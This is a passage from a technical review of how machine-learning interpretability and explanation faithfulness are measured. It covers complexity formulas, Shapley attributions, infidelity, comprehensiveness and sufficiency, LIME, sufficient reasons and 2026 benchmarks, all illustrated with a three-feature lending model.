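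These measures can distinguish between equally accurate models. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine and a random forest (two common types of complex model) had the same error. The support vector machine had straight-line effects and an interaction strength of 0.12, while the random forest had more complicated effects and an interaction strength of 0.30, so Molnar and colleagues would choose the support vector machine. But a tree of depth 2, which used a single feature and which anyone could read in seconds, had the highest main effect complexity, at 3.0. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since they designed the measures to show when explanations added afterwards will be compact and reliable, and a model can score badly on them and still be easy to read.

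### From words to a number

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, go further and call their number explainability. They first define explainability in words, as the extent of "transferable qualitative understanding" of the relationship between a model's input and its prediction, in a form that suits the recipient. This definition is close to that of Ribeiro and colleagues, from whom they take the phrase "qualitative understanding".

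To get from there to a formula, they assume that an explanation is better the fewer "cognitive chunks", or pieces of information, the recipient has to relate to one another. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate from 1956 that people can handle about seven at a time. Their first formula is therefore just 1 divided by the number of chunks. Chunks that depend on one another are harder to follow, so they add a term for interaction. They then separate the model's inputs from the contents of the explanation and give each part a weight:

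E = w1/Ni + w2/No + w3(1 − I)

E is explainability. Ni is the number of input chunks, usually the features the model uses, and No is the number of chunks in the explanation. I is the strength of interaction among the chunks, from 0 (none) to 1. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1, and each is one third by default.

Islam and colleagues applied the formula to predicting mortgage bankruptcy. With all 30 original features, E was 0.17. With seven features chosen to match lenders' traditional "five Cs" (character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle), E was 0.25. When they combined these features and presented the result as the five Cs themselves, E was 0.27, which they describe as a 60% improvement on the original. The interaction term contributed 0.15 of the original 0.17. With 30 inputs and 30 chunks in the explanation, the other two terms contributed only about 0.01 each.

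Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant (1, 1, 1) that the reasons were a low income and a missed payment. The model has three inputs and the explanation has two chunks. If I is 0.5, then

E = 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Now suppose the lender blames "a low income and a short credit history" instead. This explanation is false, because credit history never changes a decision, and it leaves out the missed payment. But there are still three inputs and two chunks, so E is still 0.44 with I held fixed. The letter that cited only the short credit history gets 0.61, because it has one chunk. Measuring interaction separately for each explanation would make this worse by penalizing the true explanation but not the false one, because a low income and a missed payment overlap in the formula, while the terms for a low income and a short credit history just add.

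The verbal definition mentions understanding and a recipient, but the formula has no term for either. Islam and colleagues call the formula a proxy and leave studies with people to future work. This is a legitimate starting point, but as Slack and colleagues note, Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a proxy only after someone has checked it against human performance. A thought experiment suggests that this proxy would do poorly on such a check. A linear model with 10,000 features and no interactions, explained by listing all 10,000 contributions, gets an E of 0.33, which is higher than the best result in the bankruptcy study, where five familiar terms summarised each prediction.

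### Models that people can read from the start

Measures of size are easier to justify as a guide to building models. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can read instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can read. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, while one that doesn't match completely is sometimes wrong, and the recipient can't tell when.

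Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate who will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the list had similar error rates on this data. Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error.

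To find short models like this one, a computer minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ (lambda) is the price of one more rule. At λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This is where a count of rules is most useful, since it gives the computer something to minimise. The analyst still has to choose λ, and with it how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

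Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. A readable model won a prize, and she reports that such models performed as well as the black boxes. More generally, she argues that finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, known together as a Rashomon set, and that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model.

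Later work mostly supports her view for tabular data. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that competitive simpler models exist when such data are noisy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) pruned formulas for four financial datasets and lost at most 0.008 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, though some more aggressive simplifications gave less stable results. Finding all the near-optimal models still takes a lot of computation, even for small trees, but *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster method that regularly recovers almost all of them.

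The wine data that Molnar and colleagues used are a counterexample of sorts. Their most accurate model predicted wine quality, rated from 0 to 10, with an average error of 0.41. The average error was 0.58 for the best model with only linear effects and 0.59 for a tree with four features. Rudin would probably reply that an analyst who can read a model can use it to improve the features, which Molnar and colleagues didn't try. Even so, a lender would have to build both a simple and a complex model to know whether the simple one is as accurate.

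Rudin thinks interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, such as small model size, because what makes a model readable depends on the field. Using few features makes sense for credit data but not for photographs, where the features are pixels. For photographs of birds, her group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a known species.

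*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model has an added layer that represents concepts from a library of more than 33,000, so a user can see which concepts contributed to an output. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Nobody could hold 33,000 concepts in mind, let alone 8 billion parameters. If this model is interpretable, it is because its parts have names, which is not something that counting the parts would measure.

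### The regression with 10,000 terms

Linear regression is the standard example of a readable model, but nobody can grasp one with 10,000 features, even though its form is just as simple.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about why a model in the first class made a decision. Under standard assumptions, it proves that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. The result ranks whole classes, so an auditor can't use it to judge how interpretable a particular regression is.

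In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a five-step test for showing that an individual model is explainable. They define a model as explainable if there is an explanation of it that is accurate, understandable to its audience, and fit for its purpose.

1. Draw the model as a graph, with a node for each input and each operation, and arrows for the flow of data.
2. Divide the graph into parts, called subgraphs.
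3. For each subgraph, state a hypothesis about what it does and give evidence that the hypothesis is true. The evidence can be a proof or an experiment, such as removing the subgraph and observing what changes, as long as the audience accepts that kind of evidence.
4. Check *structural coverage*: every node must belong to a subgraph with a valid explanation.
5. Explain, again with a hypothesis and evidence, how the parts combine into larger parts and finally into the whole model. When no combination is left unexplained, the explanation has *compositional coverage*.

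The lending model passes easily. One subgraph contains low income, the missed payment and the max operation. The hypothesis is that it adds 0.6 to the score if the applicant has a low income, a missed payment or both, and nothing otherwise. A check of the four possible cases is the evidence. A second subgraph adds 0.1 for a short credit history. The explanation of how the subgraphs combine is that the lender adds both amounts to 0.1 and refuses at 0.5 or more. Credit history therefore never decides the outcome, as the table of four scores proves.

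For the large regression, structural coverage is trivial, because each weight shows what its feature contributes. Compositional coverage is harder. The explanation "all 10,000 features add up" is true, but Merry and colleagues call it "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". A better explanation would first combine the features into meaningful groups, such as a patient's laboratory results or medications, and then combine the groups. If the features come from an automated process, such groups may not exist.

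This distinction captures what the counts miss, since two regressions of equal size can differ in whether their features form sensible groups. The test also depends heavily on its audience. The sentence "all 10,000 features add up" meets every formal condition and fails only because people would learn too little from it, and no property of the graph determines how much they need to learn.

Merry and colleagues also argue that ordinary dense neural networks fail, because every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, which leaves no natural boundaries between parts. Even a small network with 336 connections has about 10^101 possible subsets of connections to search. The lack of boundaries is a good reason for pessimism, but the number of subsets adds little to it, because a regression with 336 features has just as many and is obviously easy to divide.

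They present the test as sufficient but not necessary. A model that passes is explainable, but one that has not passed may also be explainable if nobody has yet found the right way to divide it. (One of their formal definitions uses "iff", meaning "if and only if", which contradicts this.) They also distinguish a model that is *explainable*, because a complete explanation exists, from one that is *explained*, because somebody has produced and verified that explanation. The lender's formula was explainable before anyone had explained it. A partial explanation can be measured by the share of nodes it covers, but they warn against relying on such percentages, since the missing 10% may be the part that matters most.

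### A heart-risk model under the test

Their full-scale example is PREDICT, which estimates a person's risk of heart attack, stroke and related conditions within five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. PREDICT is a Cox proportional hazards model, in which each feature multiplies the rate of these events. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms.

Merry and colleagues wrote one explanation for each predictor. For age, the hypothesis is that each additional year raises the risk by 7–8%, and the evidence is a calculation from the model's coefficients, which gives 7.8% for women and 7.0% for men. They then combined the predictors into four groups (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatments) and the groups into the whole model. They conclude that PREDICT meets the criterion for an audience of academics who know predictive models,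 though a patient would need a different explanation.

The grouping took judgement because the effect of diabetes depends on age, which is in a different group. Diabetes roughly doubles the risk at 40 but raises it by less than half at 70. The paper assigns this interaction to diabetes, which lets it describe the model as the sum of the four groups. The arithmetic is correct, but other authors could have divided the model differently and explained it another way.

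Checking the evidence also took judgement, and at least one error got through. The hypothesis about smoking is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the coefficients listed directly below it give 9% for women and 8% for men. On a strict reading, that explanation is invalid, and PREDICT has not passed the test until someone corrects the sentence. The mistake is easy to spot because the test requires each claim to appear next to its evidence. An AI tool wrote the first draft in about 15 minutes, and Merry and colleagues spent around two hours refining it. They report that they then checked every claim against the original publications, but the paper still has the placeholder "[INSERT]" where it should give the number of hours this took.

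## Explainability as agreement between explanation and model

Researchers often used to defend a new explanation method by showing a few explanations that looked right. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning individual examples that the researchers may have picked because they were convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%. Examples can't show whether an explanation matches the model. The sentence about former smokers in the PREDICT explanation also looked reasonable, and the mistake became clear only when it was compared with the model's coefficients.

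Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree and has twelve aspects. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (it answers "why not?" questions) and covariate complexity (how hard its features are to understand). Three concern its presentation: compactness (its size), composition (its format) and confidence (its statements of certainty). The last three concern the user: context (how relevant the explanation is to the user), coherence (how well it fits what the user already believes) and controllability (how much the user can change it). Of the papers that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively, 73 measured only one of the twelve aspects, often coherence, which measures how right an explanation looks.

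### Faithful, plausible and accurate

Most researchers call correctness *faithfulness*. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Plausibility*, which Nauta and colleagues include under coherence, is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing the two. When an explanation has legal consequences, the worst outcome may be one that convinces people but misrepresents the model, such as the letter that blamed the refusal on a short credit history. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that plausibility is an aim of whoever gives the explanation, and that pursuing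 it is an ethical issue.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's own accuracy. The pneumonia model did give patients with asthma a lower risk, so "asthma lowered this patient's score" would be a faithful explanation of a dangerous mistake. A doctor would find it implausible, and a researcher who judged explanations by their plausibility might discard it, even though the hospital needs that information. Nauta and colleagues note that a strange explanation may come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone. Looking sensible doesn't make an explanation reliable either. Nauta and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model.

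*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more accurate models get better explanations. The researchers applied three explanation methods to models trained on 32 datasets and found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and its explanation scores. However, faithfulness tended to be lower on cases that all the models got wrong, especially for LIME.

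Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness refers to the model's "true reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues' refers to its behaviour. Suppose two programs both make the lending model's decisions. Each stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse, but one checks income first and the other checks missed payments first. They refuse exactly the same people. "Low income" correctly describes how the income-first program reached its decision on our applicant, but the payments-first program never looked at the applicant's income. All the measures below only change inputs and record outputs, so none of them can tell the two programs apart.

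### Dividing a score among the features

Many measures of faithfulness apply to attributions. One popular attribution method, Shapley attribution, is based on a 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. In the same way, the method divides the difference between the model's score for this input and its score for the reference input among the features.

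For the refused applicant, we start from the reference input (0, 0, 0), which has a score of 0.1, and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. In the order low income, missed payment, short credit history, low income adds 0.6 to the score, the missed payment adds nothing, and the short credit history adds 0.1, for a final score of 0.8. If the missed payment comes before low income, it adds the 0.6 and low income adds nothing. Each of these two features precedes the other in three of the six possible orders, so each adds 0.3 on average. The short credit history adds 0.1 in every order, so the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

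In general, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / n(S)

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have their reference values. n(S) is the number of sets of the same size that one can form from the other features.

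Shapley values always add up to the whole difference, here 0.7. Features with the same effect in every combination get the same value, and a feature that never affects the score gets zero. Because of these properties, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a version of Shapley values to choose the reasons a lender gives in a refusal letter.

The values still depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three options. The first is to use a fixed reference input, as in the calculation above. The second is to average the score over the values that other applicants have. If all eight possible applicants are equally common, the average score is 0.6, which leaves only 0.2 to divide. Low income and the missed payment then get 0.075 each, and the short credit history gets 0.05, so its share rises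 from a seventh to a quarter even though the model and the applicant are the same. The third is to average only over applicants who share the features already in the set, which avoids unrealistic combinations but requires good estimates of how features occur together. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs.

An exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of features. That means 8 scores for the lending model and more than a billion for a model with 30 features, so most users estimate the values from a sample. Pereira and colleagues used 200 altered inputs for each explanation.

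### Testing an attribution by removing features

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes an idea that most measures of faithfulness share. Changing the features that an explanation marks as important should have a large effect on the model's output, and changing the others should not. Researchers have turned this idea into several formulas, each treating an explanation as a different claim about the model. In the table, s(x) is the score for the input, and R is a rationale.

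| Measure | Formula | Claim tested | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | average of (predicted fall in score − actual fall)² | The attributions predict how far the score falls | lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation between predicted and actual falls, for sets of one size | Sets with larger attributions cause larger falls | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | The score depends on the rationale | higher |
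| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | The rationale supports the score by itself | lower |
| Deletion curve | area under the score as features go, most important first | The score needs the top-ranked features | lower |
| Insertion curve | area under the score as features return, most important first | The top-ranked features restore the score quickly | higher |
| LIME's objective | error near the input + penalty for complexity | A simple formula matches the model near this input | lower |

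Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity for any random change I to an input x:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E is the average over the changes, and φ is the list of attributions. The attributions predict that the score will fall by I · φ, and it actually falls by f(x) − f(x − I). For the refused applicant, I is 1 for each feature the tester removes and 0 for the rest, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

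According to the Shapley values, removing low income alone should lower the score by 0.3. The score doesn't change, because the missed payment keeps it at 0.8, so the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Removing both low income and the missed payment should lower the score by 0.6, and it does. If the tester tries all seven possible removals equally often, four of them have an error of 0.09 and the others have none, so the infidelity is about 0.05. No other attribution could bring it to zero, because low income and the missed payment would each need a value of 0 to match the single removals, but their values would have to add up to 0.6 to match the joint one.

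A tester who removes only one feature at a time would prefer a different attribution, with 0 for low income, 0 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the short credit history. Its infidelity is 0, compared with 0.06 for the Shapley values, but it gives all the credit to the one feature that had no part in the refusal. A tester who always removes all three features together would be satisfied with any attribution that adds up to 0.7, even one that gives everything to the credit history. Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity for one particular mix of removals, so no other attribution can score better in a comparison that uses that mix.

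Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. The tester fixes the number of features to remove, tries many sets of that size, and correlates the predicted falls in the model's output with the actual ones. The attributions don't have to match the falls in magnitude, as long as larger attributions go with larger falls.

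For the refused applicant's Shapley values, the correlation is −1, the worst possible, when features are removed one at a time. Low income and the missed payment have the largest attributions, but removing either alone causes no fall. The credit history has the smallest attribution, and removing it causes the only fall. When features are removed in pairs, the correlation is +1, the best possible, because removing low income and the missed payment together causes by far the largest fall. Extreme correlations are likely with three features, which give only three points to correlate. Still, a correct attribution for a readable model changes from completely unfaithful to completely faithful when the tester removes two features instead of one.

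Some explanations also score well because the explanation method and the test are nearly the same calculation. Feature ablation removes one feature at a time and uses the change in the model's output as that feature's attribution. In their benchmark, Pereira and colleagues found that it often scored between 0.98 and 1 on a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 1, which they attribute to the measure removing features in a similar way. For the refused applicant, feature ablation produces the attribution 0, 0 and 0.1, which passes every test that removes a single feature but would badly mislead the applicant.

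### Testing rationales and rankings

A rationale has no numbers to check, so a tester can only compare the scores with and without it. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two measures for models that process text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The rationale is a set of words, and removing it means deleting them. Both measures are changes in the probability of the model's original answer. The lending score can replace this probability because a higher score supports the refusal. A rationale that is sufficient in the everyday sense has a low sufficiency score.

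| Rationale for the refusal | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| low income | 0.1 | 0 |
| short credit history | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| low income and short credit history | 0 | 0.1 |
| low income and missed payment | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| all three | 0 | 0.7 |

Sufficiency ranks "low income" above "short credit history", and comprehensiveness ranks them in the opposite order. Low income keeps the score high by itself, but the score also stays high without it as long as the missed payment is there. A short credit history isn't enough for a refusal by itself, but removing it always lowers the score a little. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another in this way.

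Naming all three features gives the best result on both measures, so the measures are useful only for comparing rationales of similar length. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results.

Their experiments show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. They used seven datasets in which people had marked the words that supported the right answer, and compared LIME with attention, the weights a neural network gives to words as it processes a text. Attention agreed better with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but LIME was more comprehensive on all seven. The gap was widest on articles about medical trials, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement with people (a random ranking of the words scored 0.014) but −0.002 for comprehensiveness, no better than random. That model performed poorly, so there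 may have been little for an explanation to capture. On film reviews, where the model made few mistakes, attention again agreed better with people (0.417 against LIME's 0.280) but was less comprehensive (0.129 against 0.187).

An attribution also ranks the features, so a tester can remove them in order and measure how the model's score changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves for image classifiers. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the original answer. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. In insertion, the tester starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), covering about 4% of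 one picture's pixels, most important first, was enough to change the model's classification. An older variant by Samek and colleagues replaces small squares of the picture with random pixels and averages the fall in the score, so higher values are better.

The deletion and insertion curves can also rank feature orders differently for the refused applicant. Deleting low income, then the missed payment and then the credit history gives scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and an area of 0.48. Swapping the last two features raises the area to 0.65, which is worse. For insertion, the same swap raises the area from 0.62 to 0.65, which is better, because once low income is back in the input, the missed payment adds nothing and the credit history adds 0.1.

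### LIME's compromise between fit and simplicity

LIME uses a measure of faithfulness to find an explanation in the first place. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered versions z of the input, f(z) is the original model's score, and g(z) is the simple model's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original input grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. When g is a weighted sum of features, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more, so K is the maximum length of the explanation. They acknowledge that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, although the user can still see the remaining error.

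If all eight possible applicants count equally, the best fit to the lending model is the sum of separate effects from Molnar and colleagues' method, 0.25 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.1C, whose coefficients equal the Shapley values. If the neighbourhood is narrowed so that each change to the input divides an applicant's weight by nine, the best coefficients become 0.06 for low income, 0.06 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the short credit history. With K = 1, LIME's explanation would then include only the short credit history.

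This correctly describes the score near the applicant, where changing income or payments alone does not affect it. Because the explanation uses a single feature, it also has the minimum complexity of 0 on Bhatt and colleagues' measure, which is based on how evenly an attribution spreads over the features. Criteria of local fit and simplicity can therefore favour an explanation that leaves out both reasons for the refusal. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, LIME's faithfulness varied more than that of the other two methods, and they suspect the cause is its sensitivity to the width of the neighbourhood.

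### Reasons that guarantee the decision

The results so far all depend on which altered inputs the tester tries. A definition from logic instead covers every possible input. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if the model makes the same decision for every input that shares those features' values. The set is *minimal* if this no longer holds when any one of its features is removed.

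Low income is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because every applicant with a low income scores 0.7 or 0.8. The missed payment is also sufficient. The two together guarantee a refusal as well, but that set isn't minimal, because either one is enough alone. A short credit history doesn't guarantee a refusal, since an applicant with nothing else against them scores 0.2. The refusal therefore has exactly two minimal reasons, {low income} and {missed payment}.

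DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure tests only one setting of the other features, which is usually not enough to establish a guarantee. It is enough for the lending model because an extra mark never lowers the score. If the lender refuses an applicant whose other features are all 0, it will also refuse that applicant with any other values for those features.

A guaranteed reason can still be incomplete, so the lender still has to give the applicant both minimal reasons. This becomes impractical when there are many such reasons. If a lender refuses everyone with at least ten of twenty possible marks, an applicant with all twenty has 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing ten of the marks.

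A simple procedure finds a single minimal reason. It starts with all the features and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee the decision. For the refused applicant, it returns {missed payment} if it drops low income first and {low income} if it drops the missed payment first.

Checking the guarantee takes the most computation. For a decision tree, a computer only has to follow the branches compatible with the fixed features and see whether any of them ends in a different decision. If the computer can only query the model, it may have to try every combination of the other features. With 30 yes-or-no features, two of them fixed, that is more than 268 million combinations.

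The problem remains even with access to a neural network's parameters. The network can represent any logical formula, so checking whether the empty set guarantees a "yes" can mean checking whether a formula is always true. A method that did this quickly for every network would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Barceló and colleagues used this check, among others, to rank neural networks below linear models and decision trees.

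The usual solution is to count a set of features as a reason if the decision stays the same with high probability, say in at least 95% of cases, when the other features vary at random. A tester can estimate a rate near 95% to within roughly two percentage points using about 500 random inputs per set, however many features the model has. The inventors of LIME later built a method called anchors on this idea.

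With this relaxation, the result again depends on the tester's choices. Suppose a tester requires only 70%. If all eight possible applicants are equally common, the lender refuses 75% of them, so the empty set qualifies as an explanation even though it names no features. If instead each mark independently affects one applicant in ten, the lender refuses only 19%, and the empty set fails.

The simple procedure for finding a minimal reason is also no longer reliable, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability. Take an applicant whose only mark is low income, and let all eight types of applicant be equally common again. With no features fixed, the probability of refusal is 75%, but fixing "no missed payment" lowers it to 50%. A procedure that drops features one at a time can therefore stop at {low income}, even though fixing no features already meets the 70% standard.

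## Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The refused applicant's Shapley values had the worst possible faithfulness correlation when the tester removed one feature at a time, and the best possible when the tester removed two at a time. The effect is not limited to three-feature models. Researchers have found similar reversals in models that classify photographs and process documents, but they do not agree on the cause.

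### Borrowing a test from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether measures of faithfulness rank attribution methods consistently from picture to picture, much as psychologists check whether examiners agree when ranking the same candidates. They trained one network to sort small photographs into ten classes and used four attribution methods to produce saliency maps for 10,000 test pictures. They added a fifth set of maps from an edge detector, which should rank last because it ignores the network.

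One of their measures was Samek and colleagues' AOPC, the average fall in the model's score as the tester replaces more and more pixels. The other was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in the score when the tester replaces that pixel alone. To see how well the rankings agreed across pictures, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for AOPC, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, which AOPC had consistently ranked low. The alpha for the correlation measure never exceeded 0.18. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to which map is best for a particular picture, which is what someone explaining a single decision needs to know.

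AOPC rankings also depended on the order in which pixels were replaced. The score should fall quickly when a tester replaces the most important pixels first, and slowly when the least important go first. A good map should do well in both tests. When the replacement was the average colour, gradient × input (each pixel's value times the model's sensitivity to it) came first in one test and last in the other. The edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels went first, because it marks large plain areas as unimportant, and painting over those with the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

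The replacement colour also affected the ranking. When the researchers used random colours, SHAP, a popular way of approximating Shapley values, replaced gradient × input as the top-ranked method. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and dataset, and they conclude only that such measures can be unreliable.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Later benchmarks are much larger, and their results are more mixed. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets and nine measures of faithfulness. It then compared how the measures ranked the methods, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

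Five of the nine measures, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency, correlated strongly with one another. Some of this agreement comes from how the measures are defined. One of the five uses the same removals as AOPC, and the version of sufficiency tested restores features step by step and takes the area under the curve, which makes it closer to an insertion curve than to DeYoung and colleagues' original. A sixth measure, sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh was only weakly related to one other measure.

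The remaining two, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any other measure. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are restored, from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. Because one small dip results in a 0, nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity uses the same formula as sensitivity-N, but the researchers used random noise to alter the inputs for infidelity and removed random sets of features for sensitivity-N. This probably explains most of why sensitivity-N partly agrees with the other measures, while Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity unreliable.

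Methods with high faithfulness scores also gave different results for the same model. Integrated Gradients (which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from the reference input to the real one), occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time) and raw attention were all among the four best methods for faithfulness on average. For one model that sorts scanned documents, the researchers measured the share of the most important features that came from the page image rather than from its text or layout. This share was 18% with Integrated Gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with raw attention, so a developer deciding whether the model needs the page image would get a different answer from each method.

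*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models of different designs, using the same 1,000 photographs and settings. Average faithfulness correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual pictures typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57). A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, separated the methods somewhat better, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for the testing of five measures. Scores on this second measure also changed sign between models. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's late layers, scored 0.229 on one model and −0.093 on another.

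Faithfulness correlation agreed well with other measures in one benchmark and was useless in the other. Their different settings may be why. Saifullah and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features at a time and took 200 samples. Nishankar and colleagues took only 20 samples per picture, each time changing 224 of its 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. Such small changes may barely affect a model's output. Nishankar and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, so a pixel that counted against the model's answer looked like one that supported it. They acknowledge that their finding applies to this configuration, which is close to the default in a widely used software package.

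In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) examined attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its predictions. Most of their eight measures ranked methods consistently from case to case, unlike those in Tomsett and colleagues' study. But like Tomsett and colleagues, they found low agreement between methods, and they concluded that no single measure is enough.

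### Rival concepts, an incomplete concept, or noise

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of such disagreement. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They may share one concept that is too incomplete to determine a measure. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use noisy instruments. The remedy depends on the cause. Researchers with rival concepts need to argue about what faithfulness is, those with an incomplete concept need to decide what the explanation is for, and those with noisy instruments need better ones.

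To find out which it is, they break each measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They fit eight measures into this scheme, including these five:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | a large fall in the score | none (one comparison) |
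| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | little or no fall | none (one comparison) |
| AOPC | the input as its top-ranked features go, step by step | a large fall | average |
| Infidelity | the input after random changes | a fall close to the predicted one | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random sets of features, all of one size | larger falls where the attributions are larger | correlation |

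A large fall in the score is favourable for both comprehensiveness and AOPC, but the two measures use different altered inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both the altered input and the favourable response. If the rationale is "low income", the tester removes the low income and keeps the applicant's other two marks to measure comprehensiveness, and keeps only the low income to measure sufficiency. A large fall in the score would be good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

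Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the concept is incomplete. Their argument has four premises:

1. All these measures judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original input and for altered ones. The people who use them therefore share a standard of accuracy and don't have rival concepts.
2. The scheme reproduces each measure's ranking of explanations exactly. The measures therefore define different quantities, and are not just different estimates of the same one.
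3. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the usual forms of explanation leave the claim open. "Low income" could mean that the score depends on the low income, or that a low income is enough for it. An attribution could be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way to pick out the top few.
4. The purpose of the explanation can supply the missing claim.

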